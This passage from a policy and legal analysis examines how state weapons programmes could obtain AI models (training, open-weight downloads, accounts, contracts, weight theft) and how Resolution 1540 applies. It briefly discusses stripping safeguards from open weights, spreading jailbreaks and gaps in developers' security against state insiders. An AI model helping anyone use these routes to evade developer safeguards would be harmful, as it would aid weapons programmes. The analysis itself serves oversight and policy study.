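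| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s; recent military research raises concerns | Has never admitted having had an offensive programme, and says that it complies with the convention |

The State Department's findings differ in strength. It accuses Russia and North Korea of running programmes now, but on Iran it describes an intention and on China a concern about compliance. Its evidence on Russia includes continuing renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons, though overhead images of construction at a laboratory can't show its purpose.

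More recent official statements add little detail. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that North Korea kept biological and chemical weapons for use in war or in unconventional attacks, according to the Taiwanese news report *對日韓構成威脅！金正恩核彈「能打擊美國本土」 俄烏戰累積經驗* (羅, 2026). North Korea is open about having nuclear weapons, while Iran says it does not want any.

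The accusations about chemical weapons rest more on actual use. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reprints a report that Dutch military intelligence had confirmed Russian use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers in trenches. Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports an April 2022 State Department finding that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria were failing to keep their commitments under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's government at the time denied the charge. After it fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate with the OPCW.

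An American finding is serious evidence, but the public version gives conclusions while most of the intelligence stays secret. Intelligence services have also both overestimated and underestimated weapons programmes. Cross and Carus recall that the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons in the Second World War, knew almost nothing about how far Japan had got, and later badly underestimated the Soviet programme. In 2003 the United States went to war partly over an Iraqi biological programme that its own investigators later could not find.

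None of these governments' accusers has published evidence that AI has been used in a banned biological or chemical programme, and there appears to be none in other public sources. The State Department comes closest, with one sentence saying that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. That is a claim about ability, which thousands of university departments also have. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported the finding as though China's military was already using AI in its toxin research. Mauroni and Cross, who take the Chinese threat seriously, admit that there is little reliable public information about any Chinese programme. They are worried that Chinese officers have stopped writing openly about biological weapons, since the work may now be secret, but the officers may also have lost interest.

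The lack of evidence does not show that governments are abstaining, because the public record would probably look much the same today if one of these four governments were using AI. Cross and Carus point out that intelligence services look for observable signs such as large facilities, special military units and training exercises, and that biological weapons research is almost indistinguishable from civilian research. A scientist running a model on a government computer would be even harder to notice.

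### When biodefence looks like a weapon

Even a government that opened its computers to outsiders might not convince them that its research was defensive. Protecting people against a pathogen requires studying how it causes disease, and often imagining how an enemy might use it. Malet (2012) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research on the pathogens an attacker would use, and argues that states afraid of one another stepped up such work after 1972, just as genetic engineering was arriving. Cross and Carus are more cautious about this explanation because in most cases nobody knows exactly why a programme began. But they agree that the Allies organised their wartime programmes to retaliate against German biological weapons, and that Germany turned out to be much less advanced than the Allies had feared.

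An American project shows how close defensive research can come to prohibited weapons work. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the Pentagon planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. The project, known as Jefferson, was meant to test whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would protect them against the strain. The Pentagon regarded the work as defensive and therefore lawful. Critics replied that the United States would have been alarmed to find Russia or Iran doing the same in secret, and complained that it had left such secret projects out of its yearly reports to the other treaty parties.

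The Pentagon had a good case under the treaty's criteria of purpose and quantity, because testing a vaccine takes only a small amount of the strain.

Government scientists might ask an AI model to predict whether a vaccine would still work against altered strains. The prediction could help a vaccine developer improve the vaccine or a weapons designer choose a strain. It is a file, and one copy serves either purpose, so there is no quantity of agent to indicate which was intended. Evidence of the purpose has to come from who ordered the study, whether the results went to doctors or to a weapons unit, whether the same office also works on ways of spreading the agent, and whether the government told other countries about the study. Depending on these facts, the same prediction could be part of lawful protective work or the start of a breach.

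The purpose of research can also change after the research is finished. The State Department objects partly because Iran keeps the "flexibility" to turn legitimate research towards lethal agents if its leaders demand it, though American officials do not know whether the leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. Any government with good vaccine laboratories has some of this flexibility, even if it does not want it. If AI shortens the time between a leader's decision and a usable weapon, more governments will have this flexibility, and their neighbours will have less time to notice that the purpose has changed.

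## How a state programme could obtain a model, and which rules apply

A government that wants AI for a weapons programme can train its own model, download one, open an ordinary account with a developer, sign a contract with one, or steal a model. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban the weapons whichever route the government takes, but they do not regulate how governments obtain software. Most rules on that come from companies and national law.

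| Route | Main rule besides the treaties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model | Export controls on advanced chips | The exporting country, mainly the United States |
| Downloading an open-weight model | The licence, if it restricts uses | The developer, through the courts |
| Using an ordinary account | The developer's usage policy, and sanctions law | The developer, and the US Treasury for American sanctions |
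| Contracting with a developer | The contract and the laws it refers to | The two parties |
| Stealing model weights | Criminal law on hacking and trade secrets | Police and prosecutors in the developer's country |

### Building a model

No treaty forbids a government from training an AI model. Training one specifically for a biological or chemical weapon could count as part of developing the weapon, but other governments would have to learn of the training and prove its purpose.

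Many programmes could not afford to train a general model. In a study of how developers can protect their models, RAND (2024) cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second figure is roughly the state laboratory's entire annual budget, so the laboratory would probably have to wait for its government to train a general model for other reasons. A specialised model for one task, such as predicting protein shapes, needs much less computing, and an established programme might well train one.

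The main outside control is on chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though the details have changed several times. The controls make training slower and more expensive, but they do not cover chips that a country designs and makes itself. Exporters also cannot easily tell whether a national computing centre is working on weather forecasts or nerve agents.

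President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required American companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order would have done little about foreign state programmes, and none of the three weapons treaties requires governments to report their training runs to one another.

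### Downloading an open-weight model

Downloading a trained model is far cheaper than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to run a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). That is under five dollars for 750,000 words. The state laboratory would need no account, and the developer would never see its questions.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that misuse is harder to monitor when people can download a model's weights than when they use the model through the developer's servers. It adds that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal takedown requests. A government with its own data centre need not worry about such requests.

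The model's built-in refusals offer little protection either. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warned that a model with public weights might be unable to pass the ASL-3 tests against misuse, because users could probably remove the safeguards easily.

The only remaining restrictions are those in the licence. The terms for Meta's Llama models forbid military and nuclear uses, among others. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back. That same month, Meta allowed American defence and security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, so whether its military ban applies now depends on which government is using the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under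 the MIT licence, which does not restrict uses.

American export controls generally exempt published technology. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it left out open-weight ones. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. (Whether Resolution 1540 obliges states to have such controls is a separate question.)

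The decision to release a model is therefore the last point at which anyone can control who gets it. RAND advises basing this decision on whether the model's risks justify restricting access. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and reported that it still did not reach the "High" level. This was a careful precaution, but "High" concerns help to novices, so the result does not show how much the model could help a state laboratory, which can also download it.

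### Using an ordinary account

The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The companies enforce this themselves by filtering questions and answers, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. Anthropic's version 2.2 also mentioned calling in law enforcement when appropriate. The prospect of arrest is a serious threat to a novice, but less so to a state laboratory, because the local police work for the same government.

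Anthropic exempts trusted users from its classifiers, since many biologists have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. In 2024, it planned to judge applicants for special access on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their project was. A national biodefence institute could do well on both criteria. Version 2.2 suggested combining such access with monitoring and record-keeping, but the developer would still have to judge the purpose of the work from an application and a record of the institute's questions.

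Two other rules concern who the customer is. American sanctions largely prohibit companies from selling services to Iran and North Korea, and a company can face civil penalties even if it did not know who the customer was. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by entities in countries where it does not sell, such as China. This rule would exclude a subsidiary of a Chinese state enterprise wherever it was based. It might miss the proxy, which the ministry secretly funds but does not own.

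State-linked users open ordinary accounts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. Chemical manufacturers were among the targets, but Anthropic described the campaign as espionage and did not connect it to chemical weapons. In August 2025, it had reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, which earns money for their government. OpenAI's reports that year described hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud through accounts linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

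None of these cases concerned CBRN weapons. This is weak evidence that governments are not trying to use models for such weapons, because companies choose which cases to publish and might report the most sensitive ones only to the authorities. The cases show that a developer can sometimes identify a state-linked user, at least when that user attacks other people's computers and leaves traces there. Someone who only asks scientific questions leaves no such traces outside the account.

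### Contracting with a developer

A government on good terms with a developer can buy access to its models, and can get much more from the developer than an account holder does. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions. An amendment of February 2026 lets OpenAI place its engineers inside the military.

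Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the terms stricter for the companies in January 2026 by ordering that contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, according to Lawfare. Anthropic refused because it feared that the military would use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

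Seven other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) names them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. All seven agreements permit "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints part of one of these contracts. The department may use the model "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The published text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI keeps control of its safety filters, runs the model on cloud servers, involves its own security-cleared staff, and can end the contract if the department violates it. The Intercept received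 two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said these were drafts and the final contract had no such provision.

For an American agency, "lawful" rules out making biological and chemical weapons, because the United States has joined the conventions that ban them and federal statutes make such work a crime. It does not rule out designing nuclear warheads, which the NPT allows the United States to do. "Lawful" would be a weaker limit for a government that had joined neither convention and had no such statutes.

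In a classified project, the government's own lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether a particular use is lawful, and outsiders might never hear of the question. OpenAI's filters could still block a request, and its engineers might object. But if a company's staff carried out forbidden work on the ministry's instructions, the state would be responsible for the breach.

The exceptions AI developers have published for governments have been narrower than the Pentagon's new wording. In June 2024, Anthropic began allowing selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept its ban on designing or using weapons. No major developer appears to have published an exception for biological or chemical weapons.

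The Pentagon's contracts do not directly cover American warhead designers, who work at Department of Energy laboratories that have their own arrangements with AI companies. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and said that its researchers with security clearances would help review selected uses. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Livermore was offering Claude to about 10,000 staff. Neither company said that scientists would design warheads with its model.

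The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for these laboratories, has also helped to keep other people from using AI for nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency on a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as those about power stations or medicine. The classifier was 96% accurate in early tests, and Anthropic was already using it on conversations with Claude. The company needed the agency's help because much of the knowledge about which nuclear information is dangerous is secret.

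The same agency was helping to block the public's questions about nuclear weapons while its own laboratories acquired AI models. The classifier is a real obstacle to a foreign weapons laboratory using an ordinary account, but the early results do not show how it would handle questions from a professional weapons physicist.

### Stealing model weights

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Hacking a company and stealing its trade secrets for a foreign government are crimes in the United States, and many other countries have similar laws. Prosecutors can charge an employee who helps, but they can seldom arrest an intelligence officer who stays in their own country, so the main protection is the developer's security.

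RAND defines five levels of security for a model, each designed to protect against a more capable class of attacker. Level 1 is designed to protect against amateurs, level 2 against professional opportunists, level 3 against crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 against the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 against those agencies' top-priority operations.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as version 2.2 defined it in May 2025, covered attacks by terrorists, criminal hackers, corporate spies and most employees. It also covered state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not those that single out Anthropic. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.

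Version 2.2 excluded more insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider working for a state and every sophisticated insider, by which it meant anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal the model did not change the risk much, because its lower weapons threshold was about mass access through jailbreaks.

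This reasoning is sound if the attackers are novices. A jailbreak that spreads online could help thousands of them, while a spy who steals the weights gives them to one government, which would probably not share them. If the attacker is a state weapons programme, one theft is enough. Treating novices as the main attackers therefore weakened the case for protecting the weights against the people a government would recruit.

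Anthropic had a different reason for leaving out state programmes that target it specifically. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these programmes' ability to do harm. This expectation was plausible for the models of early 2025, but it is harder to defend since Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 without safeguards, because a thief would have the model in roughly that form.

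Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy again ties security to the attacker:

| Threshold | Whom the developer should guard against | Security recommended to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Novel weapons | Threat actors, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Roughly RAND level 4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses |
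| Automated research in key fields | All users, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly RAND level 4 | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |

For models at the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends level 4 security, which is meant to protect against ordinary state operations, but it promises only to do no worse than a standard that originally excluded states targeting the company. Its actual security may be much better. Anthropic places its models below the threshold, so weapons risk does not yet trigger the level 4 recommendation for them.

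The recommended level also depends on which attackers are already subject to a credible safety regime. Anthropic writes that, for automated research, developers need not guard their weights against those attackers. Membership of a weapons treaty would be a poor substitute for such a regime, since the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention.

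Other developers have also planned for attackers with modest capabilities. Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study, criticises an earlier Google DeepMind framework in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The framework called for only security level 2 when a model substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that level does not stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo thinks market forces will not correct this, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not.

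Perhaps no AI company can keep out a determined state. Nevo writes that no existing facility can make full use of a leading model and also protect it from the most capable states, and that building full-scale facilities that could do both would take tens of billions of dollars and government help. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect research know-how, which is harder to secure than model weights. Keeping it from highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on staff travel and remote work. Even for security level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) claims only that it "could plausibly thwart" such states' top-priority operations.

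Estimates of what states can do are less certain than estimates for weaker attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about leading state agencies. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know of never become public. RAND also mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign government acting in secret. A developer would find theft much harder to prevent if its own government were willing to use state power against it at home.

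### Military and national security exclusions in AI law

If a government obtains a model for military use, European AI law mostly does not apply to that use. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries.

The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a defence laboratory in the EU also lets a hospital use its system, the Act can apply to the hospital's use. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among the customers. The proxy could in principle claim the exclusion as a military contractor, but it would have to admit whom it was working for.

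The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. Matters of national defence fall outside it altogether. A security service developing a poison for assassinations in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention could hardly meet the condition on national security activities. A defence ministry doing the same work could try to rely on the defence exclusion, which has no such condition.

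The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. That law includes strong bans on biological and chemical weapons, but the conventions do not require a defence ministry to check whether the models it uses have dangerous abilities, or to tell other governments that it has these models.

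## What Resolution 1540 requires

Resolution 1540 is a binding Security Council decision, so every UN member must comply with it, whereas a government can decline to join a treaty. It requires governments to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The resolution does not bind terrorists or companies directly. Each government applies the laws and controls to the people under its authority.

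### Why the Council acted

In 2004 many more states were outside the weapons treaties than are today. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, counted 151 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and 164 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, when the UN had 191 members. A group working on a weapon in a country outside the treaties might have broken no law there. Only the chemical convention expressly required its parties to make private weapons work a crime. Van Ham and Bosch (2007), in *Global Non-Proliferation and Counter-Terrorism*, describe the existing treaties as important but inadequate.

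According to the International Peace Institute (2012), much of the concern behind the resolution came from revelations in late 2003 that A. Q. Khan's black-market network had been selling nuclear goods or know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network relied on ordinary commerce. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how governments intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia to Libya.

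Terrorism had led governments to see private actors as potential recipients of weapons. As SIPRI notes, the Khan affair showed that they could also be suppliers. Khan's known customers were governments, so a resolution about non-state actors could also hinder state weapons programmes by cutting off the businesses that supplied them.

Britain had suggested a counter-proliferation committee to its EU partners in early 2003, and by October the five permanent members of the Council were discussing a draft resolution. The December drafts asked states to "interdict" suspicious shipments, or stop them in transit, and China agreed to the text only after the others dropped that word. The Council held an open meeting on 22 April 2004, where more than 30 non-members commented, and adopted the resolution unanimously six days later.

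### What Chapter VII adds

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council respond to threats to peace. Once the Council determines that a threat exists, it can order measures short of force, such as sanctions, or authorise military action. All UN members must carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 this duty prevails over their other treaty obligations.

The Council normally uses Chapter VII against a particular country or in a particular conflict. Before Resolution 1540, it had made general rules of this kind only once, in Resolution 1373 of 2001, which required all countries to adopt laws against terrorism. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* notes that the 2004 resolution follows the same approach.

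Since 2004, Resolution 1540 has required even Israel, which has fully joined none of the three weapons treaties, to prohibit private weapons work and control the relevant exports. The resolution did not extend the treaties' rules about states' own weapons to Israel or any other state. A government outside the Biological Weapons Convention that develops a biological weapon in its own laboratory may break other law, but doing so does not in itself breach the resolution.

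Some governments worried about Chapter VII because the Council has used it to authorise wars. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier and claimed earlier resolutions allowed it. Pakistan feared that a reference to combating threats "by all means" could justify force against a state that failed to comply. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agree that the resolution does not authorise force, since it lacks the wording the Council uses to do so.

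### The main paragraphs

The verb in each paragraph indicates its legal force. In paragraphs 1 to 3 the Council "decides" what all states "shall" do, which creates a legal duty. In most of the later paragraphs it "calls upon" or "invites" states to act, and Datan regards these passages as only politically binding.

Paragraph 1 forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that are trying to make, obtain, move or use the weapons. This covers advice as well as materials, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention leaves unclear whether a government may advise a private group abroad. If a group is working on a weapon, a government that trains the group's scientists for that work breaches the resolution even if it sends them no materials. But the group must already be trying to get a weapon, so ordinary aid to a laboratory that turns to weapons work years later would not count.

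Paragraph 2 requires "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, holding, moving or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance the work. Reaching Critical Will summarises this as a duty to make such conduct a crime. The text is slightly looser, because it requires states to prohibit the conduct but leaves the method to "national procedures". Still, a ban on private nerve agents would hardly be effective without criminal penalties.

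The prohibition applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", but it also covers other purposes. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that the resolution deliberately uses a broader concept than terrorism. The prohibition therefore covers a dealer who wants only money.

**Paragraph 3** covers physical goods and trade. States must account for sensitive items, secure and physically protect them, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports. The export controls must also cover goods passing through a country, services such as financing and transport, and the end user, whoever finally receives the goods. If such controls had worked along the Khan network's whole route, the Malaysian factory would have needed a licence, an official would have asked who wanted the parts, and customs officers in each port could have held them.

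Unlike the first two paragraphs, paragraph 3 is not limited to non-state actors. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that its controls must apply whether a state, a company or a terrorist group is handling the items. A government must secure the pathogens in its own laboratories and control exports even when the customer is a foreign ministry. Of the resolution's binding duties, this one does the most to obstruct state weapons programmes, at least those that buy abroad.

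The scope of paragraph 3 depends on the term "related materials". The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines them as "materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", or on a national control list, that could help someone design, make or use the weapons or their means of delivery. An item that could help in this way counts only if a treaty, an arrangement between exporting countries or a national list also covers it.

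One such arrangement is the Australia Group, whose members control exports of items such as corrosion-resistant chemical reactors. In 2004 it had just over 30 members, and Pakistan told the Council that nobody could automatically impose such groups' lists on non-members. Paragraph 6 calls on states to develop their own lists "when necessary" but does not require them to. Two governments may therefore both say they comply while controlling different goods.

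The resolution also defines "means of delivery" narrowly, as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for these weapons. The definition doesn't cover a crop-spraying aircraft or an envelope, though anthrax inside the envelope would still be a biological weapon under the resolution's other paragraphs.

Under **paragraph 5**, no duty in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states therefore keep their special position under the NPT, and parties to the biological and chemical conventions are still bound by the bans on their own weapons. Without this paragraph, a government might have used Article 103 of the UN Charter to argue that the resolution overrode a treaty.

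**Paragraph 8(d)** calls on states to work with industry and the public and to inform them of their obligations. A small manufacturer may not know that a valve it sells is on a control list. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes two recent efforts. In March 2026 the resolution's experts met the delivery company DHL, which explained how it checks shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. In May the German export control office and UNODA held a conference for universities in Tirana, where Albania's deputy defence minister said that people in the region still did not understand export controls well enough.

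### The meaning of "lawful authority"

Paragraphs 1 and 2 depend on who counts as a non-state actor. The resolution defines the term as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when carrying out an activity that the resolution covers. A person's status can therefore change over time.

| Case | Under lawful authority? | Non-state actor? |
|---|---|---|
| The novice or the funded group, working for themselves | No | Yes |
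| Scientists at the state laboratory, following official orders | Generally yes | Generally no |
| One of those scientists, secretly selling samples for money | No | Yes |
| A company moving chemical weapons to a destruction plant with a government permit | Yes | No |
| The same company without the permit | No | Yes |
| A dealer selling centrifuge parts on his own account | No | Yes |
| The proxy | Disputed | Disputed |

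Khan, whose network prompted the resolution, is hard to classify under its definition of a non-state actor. He had long run a government laboratory, but in February 2004 he said on Pakistani television that he had acted without the government's authorisation, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. If his statement was true, he was a non-state actor in those deals. Datan finds it unclear whether the definition would have covered the network, because it was closely tied to the Pakistani state and the lines of authority had been deliberately blurred. The independent businesses that made parts for the network fit the definition more clearly.

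Several years later, specialists at a workshop on nuclear trafficking also struggled to distinguish between different types of state and non-state actors, according to Nautilus Institute's *1540 Summary Report* (2011). Their examples of people in trafficking supply chains included thieves inside nuclear facilities, brokers, smugglers, scientists and engineers.

Whether the proxy is a non-state actor depends on the word "lawful", which the resolution does not define. On a narrow reading, authority is lawful if the official who gave it had the power to do so under the country's own law. A company that a ministry had properly hired for secret weapons work would then not be a non-state actor. On a wider reading, the authority must also be lawful under international law. A government that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention cannot lawfully authorise anyone to make a biological weapon,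 so the proxy would be a non-state actor even with a signed contract.

The wider reading would also make the staff of the state laboratory non-state actors, because the ministry cannot lawfully order them to make the weapon either. Paragraph 2 would then amount to a second ban on state programmes, although the sponsors presented the resolution as a measure against terrorists and traffickers. The narrow reading is therefore more convincing as applied to government staff. It may not help the proxy much, though, because a ministry that paid through intermediaries and avoided written orders might struggle to show that it had given any authority under its own law.

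If the proxy is a non-state actor, the ministry has supported it in breach of paragraph 1. If a government that belongs to the biological or chemical convention says it authorised the work, it supplies much of the evidence needed to attribute the work to the state and so prove a breach of that convention. A government outside the conventions could admit authorising the work with less risk. Either way, the accuser must first discover the arrangement.

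Because of the words "any State", a company that works in one country with lawful authority from another country's government is not a non-state actor. Paragraph 2 therefore does not oblige the host country to prohibit its work. The host must still control the sensitive goods that the company buys, stores and ships, because paragraph 3 applies to everyone.

### The committee and its record

Paragraph 4 set up a committee to report to the Council on how states carry out the resolution. All 15 Council members belong to it, and because it works by consensus, each can block a decision. A group of experts helps the committee fill in a matrix, a standard table of laws and controls, for each country. The committee also tries to match governments that need help with governments that offer it.

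The committee's first mandate was for two years. After several extensions, the Council voted unanimously on 30 November 2022 to renew it until 30 November 2032, in Resolution 2663. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) nevertheless describes the negotiations as difficult. Mexico, which chaired the committee, had circulated the first draft only 16 days before the vote. According to the United Nations (2022), the new mandate requires a comprehensive review of implementation after five years, due by December 2027, and another before the next renewal.

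The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025) reports that 185 member states had submitted a first report by August 2025 and eight had not. Forty-eight had submitted national priorities or action plans. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as their point of contact.

These figures do not show how many governments enforce the rules. A state counts as having reported even if its report is old. Liberia, for example, last sent one in 2013. There seems to be no recent public figure for the share of required measures in force worldwide. UNODA gives a partial indication for Southeast Asia, where only six of the eleven ASEAN members have export control legislation, 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory.

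In 2025 the committee went through six versions of its yearly programme of work without adopting one. The United States accused China of preventing agreement by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade, which China denied. The United States also accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events, including a forum on the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia argued that the committee was not supposed to control or oversee states.

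The committee agreed on its next programme more easily. A British diplomat told UNODA that her team had drafted it to avoid subjects likely to cause disagreement, and that the draft needed only minor changes. The committee adopted the programme in February 2026, and it runs until 31 January 2027. It concentrates on technical help, involving more states in the committee's activities, and scheduling events so that more states can attend.

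The Council discussed the committee's progress on 16 March 2026. An automatically generated record, UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026), shows that the committee had a programme but no chair, because Council members had not agreed on who should lead their committees. The United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, gave the briefing instead. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled, or about one expert for every 32 countries. Britain complained that other members were still blocking the experts from attending events. Russia again opposed adding terrorism, sanctions or new technologies to the committee's work.

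Preparations for the 2027 review have nevertheless begun. The committee agreed on a procedure in December 2025, started updating the matrices, and asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. In UNODA's June issue, the British diplomat said the timetable had to allow for the vacancies among the experts and for slower translation after UN staff cuts.

### Criticisms and replies

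In 2004, India objected that the 15-member Security Council was taking on the power to legislate for every country, and asked who would monitor the monitors. Several other governments would have preferred a treaty. Supporters replied that the danger was too pressing to wait for one. Negotiators had spent years on a UN convention against nuclear terrorism, which they finished only in 2005, whereas the negotiations on Resolution 1540 took seven months, according to Ahlström, writing for SIPRI. Supporters also argue that the Council did not exactly legislate, since each government writes its own laws.

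The urgency explains why the Council acted, but not why so few states wrote the text. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, the open meeting led to very few changes, and the real negotiations took place in private. They thought the test would be whether governments accepted such resolutions as binding and carried them out. The 185 national reports are fairly good evidence of acceptance, but much weaker evidence that governments have done what the resolution requires.

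Critics also complain that nuclear-armed states were policing everyone else. The five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, wrote the early drafts, which did not mention disarmament. Some drafts referred to "illicit acquisition" of the weapons, which suggested that acquisition could also be lawful. The version put to the vote omitted that phrase and mentioned disarmament twice in its preamble. Many governments still shared the view of Norway, which called non-proliferation and disarmament two sides of the same coin.

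The complaint about arsenals remains unanswered because Resolution 1540 does not require any government, nuclear-armed or not, to give up its own weapons. In the Council's defence, paragraphs 1 to 3 bind the permanent members too, and they have had security problems of their own. In 2004, for example, the nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos closed temporarily after computer disks with nuclear secrets seemed to have been stolen. Paragraph 5 also leaves the NPT's disarmament duty intact.

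Small countries object on more practical grounds, because they need the same kinds of controls as large exporters but have far fewer lawyers and customs officers. In a Council debate in 2007, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that even reporting could be hard for small states. Paragraph 7 invites richer governments to help, and by August 2025 the committee was dealing with 33 requests from 24 states. In April 2026, for example, Germany paid for a workshop where more than 40 people from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and other institutions worked on a national plan.

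The word "appropriate" also lets a country with no chemical industry do less than a major producer. This is fair to the country, but traffickers can choose the port with the weakest controls.

Governments that neglect their duties face no automatic penalty. The committee can report them to the Council, but the Council would need a new decision to act, and any permanent member could veto it. The matrix is not a verdict on compliance either. Supporters of this arrangement think help achieves more than threats. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst cite the committee set up under Resolution 1373, which avoided condemning governments and found out what assistance they needed. This works for a government that wants better controls and cannot afford them, but a ministry that secretly funds a proxy has no reason to ask for help detecting it.

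## Whether Resolution 1540 covers AI models

Suppose a private company finds in testing that its new general-purpose AI model gives novices significant uplift towards a biological weapon. The company can sell access through its own servers or publish the weights. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 long before anyone could build such a model, and the text mentions neither AI nor software. Whether the company's government must do anything about the model depends on how broadly the resolution's terms can be read.

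### Related materials

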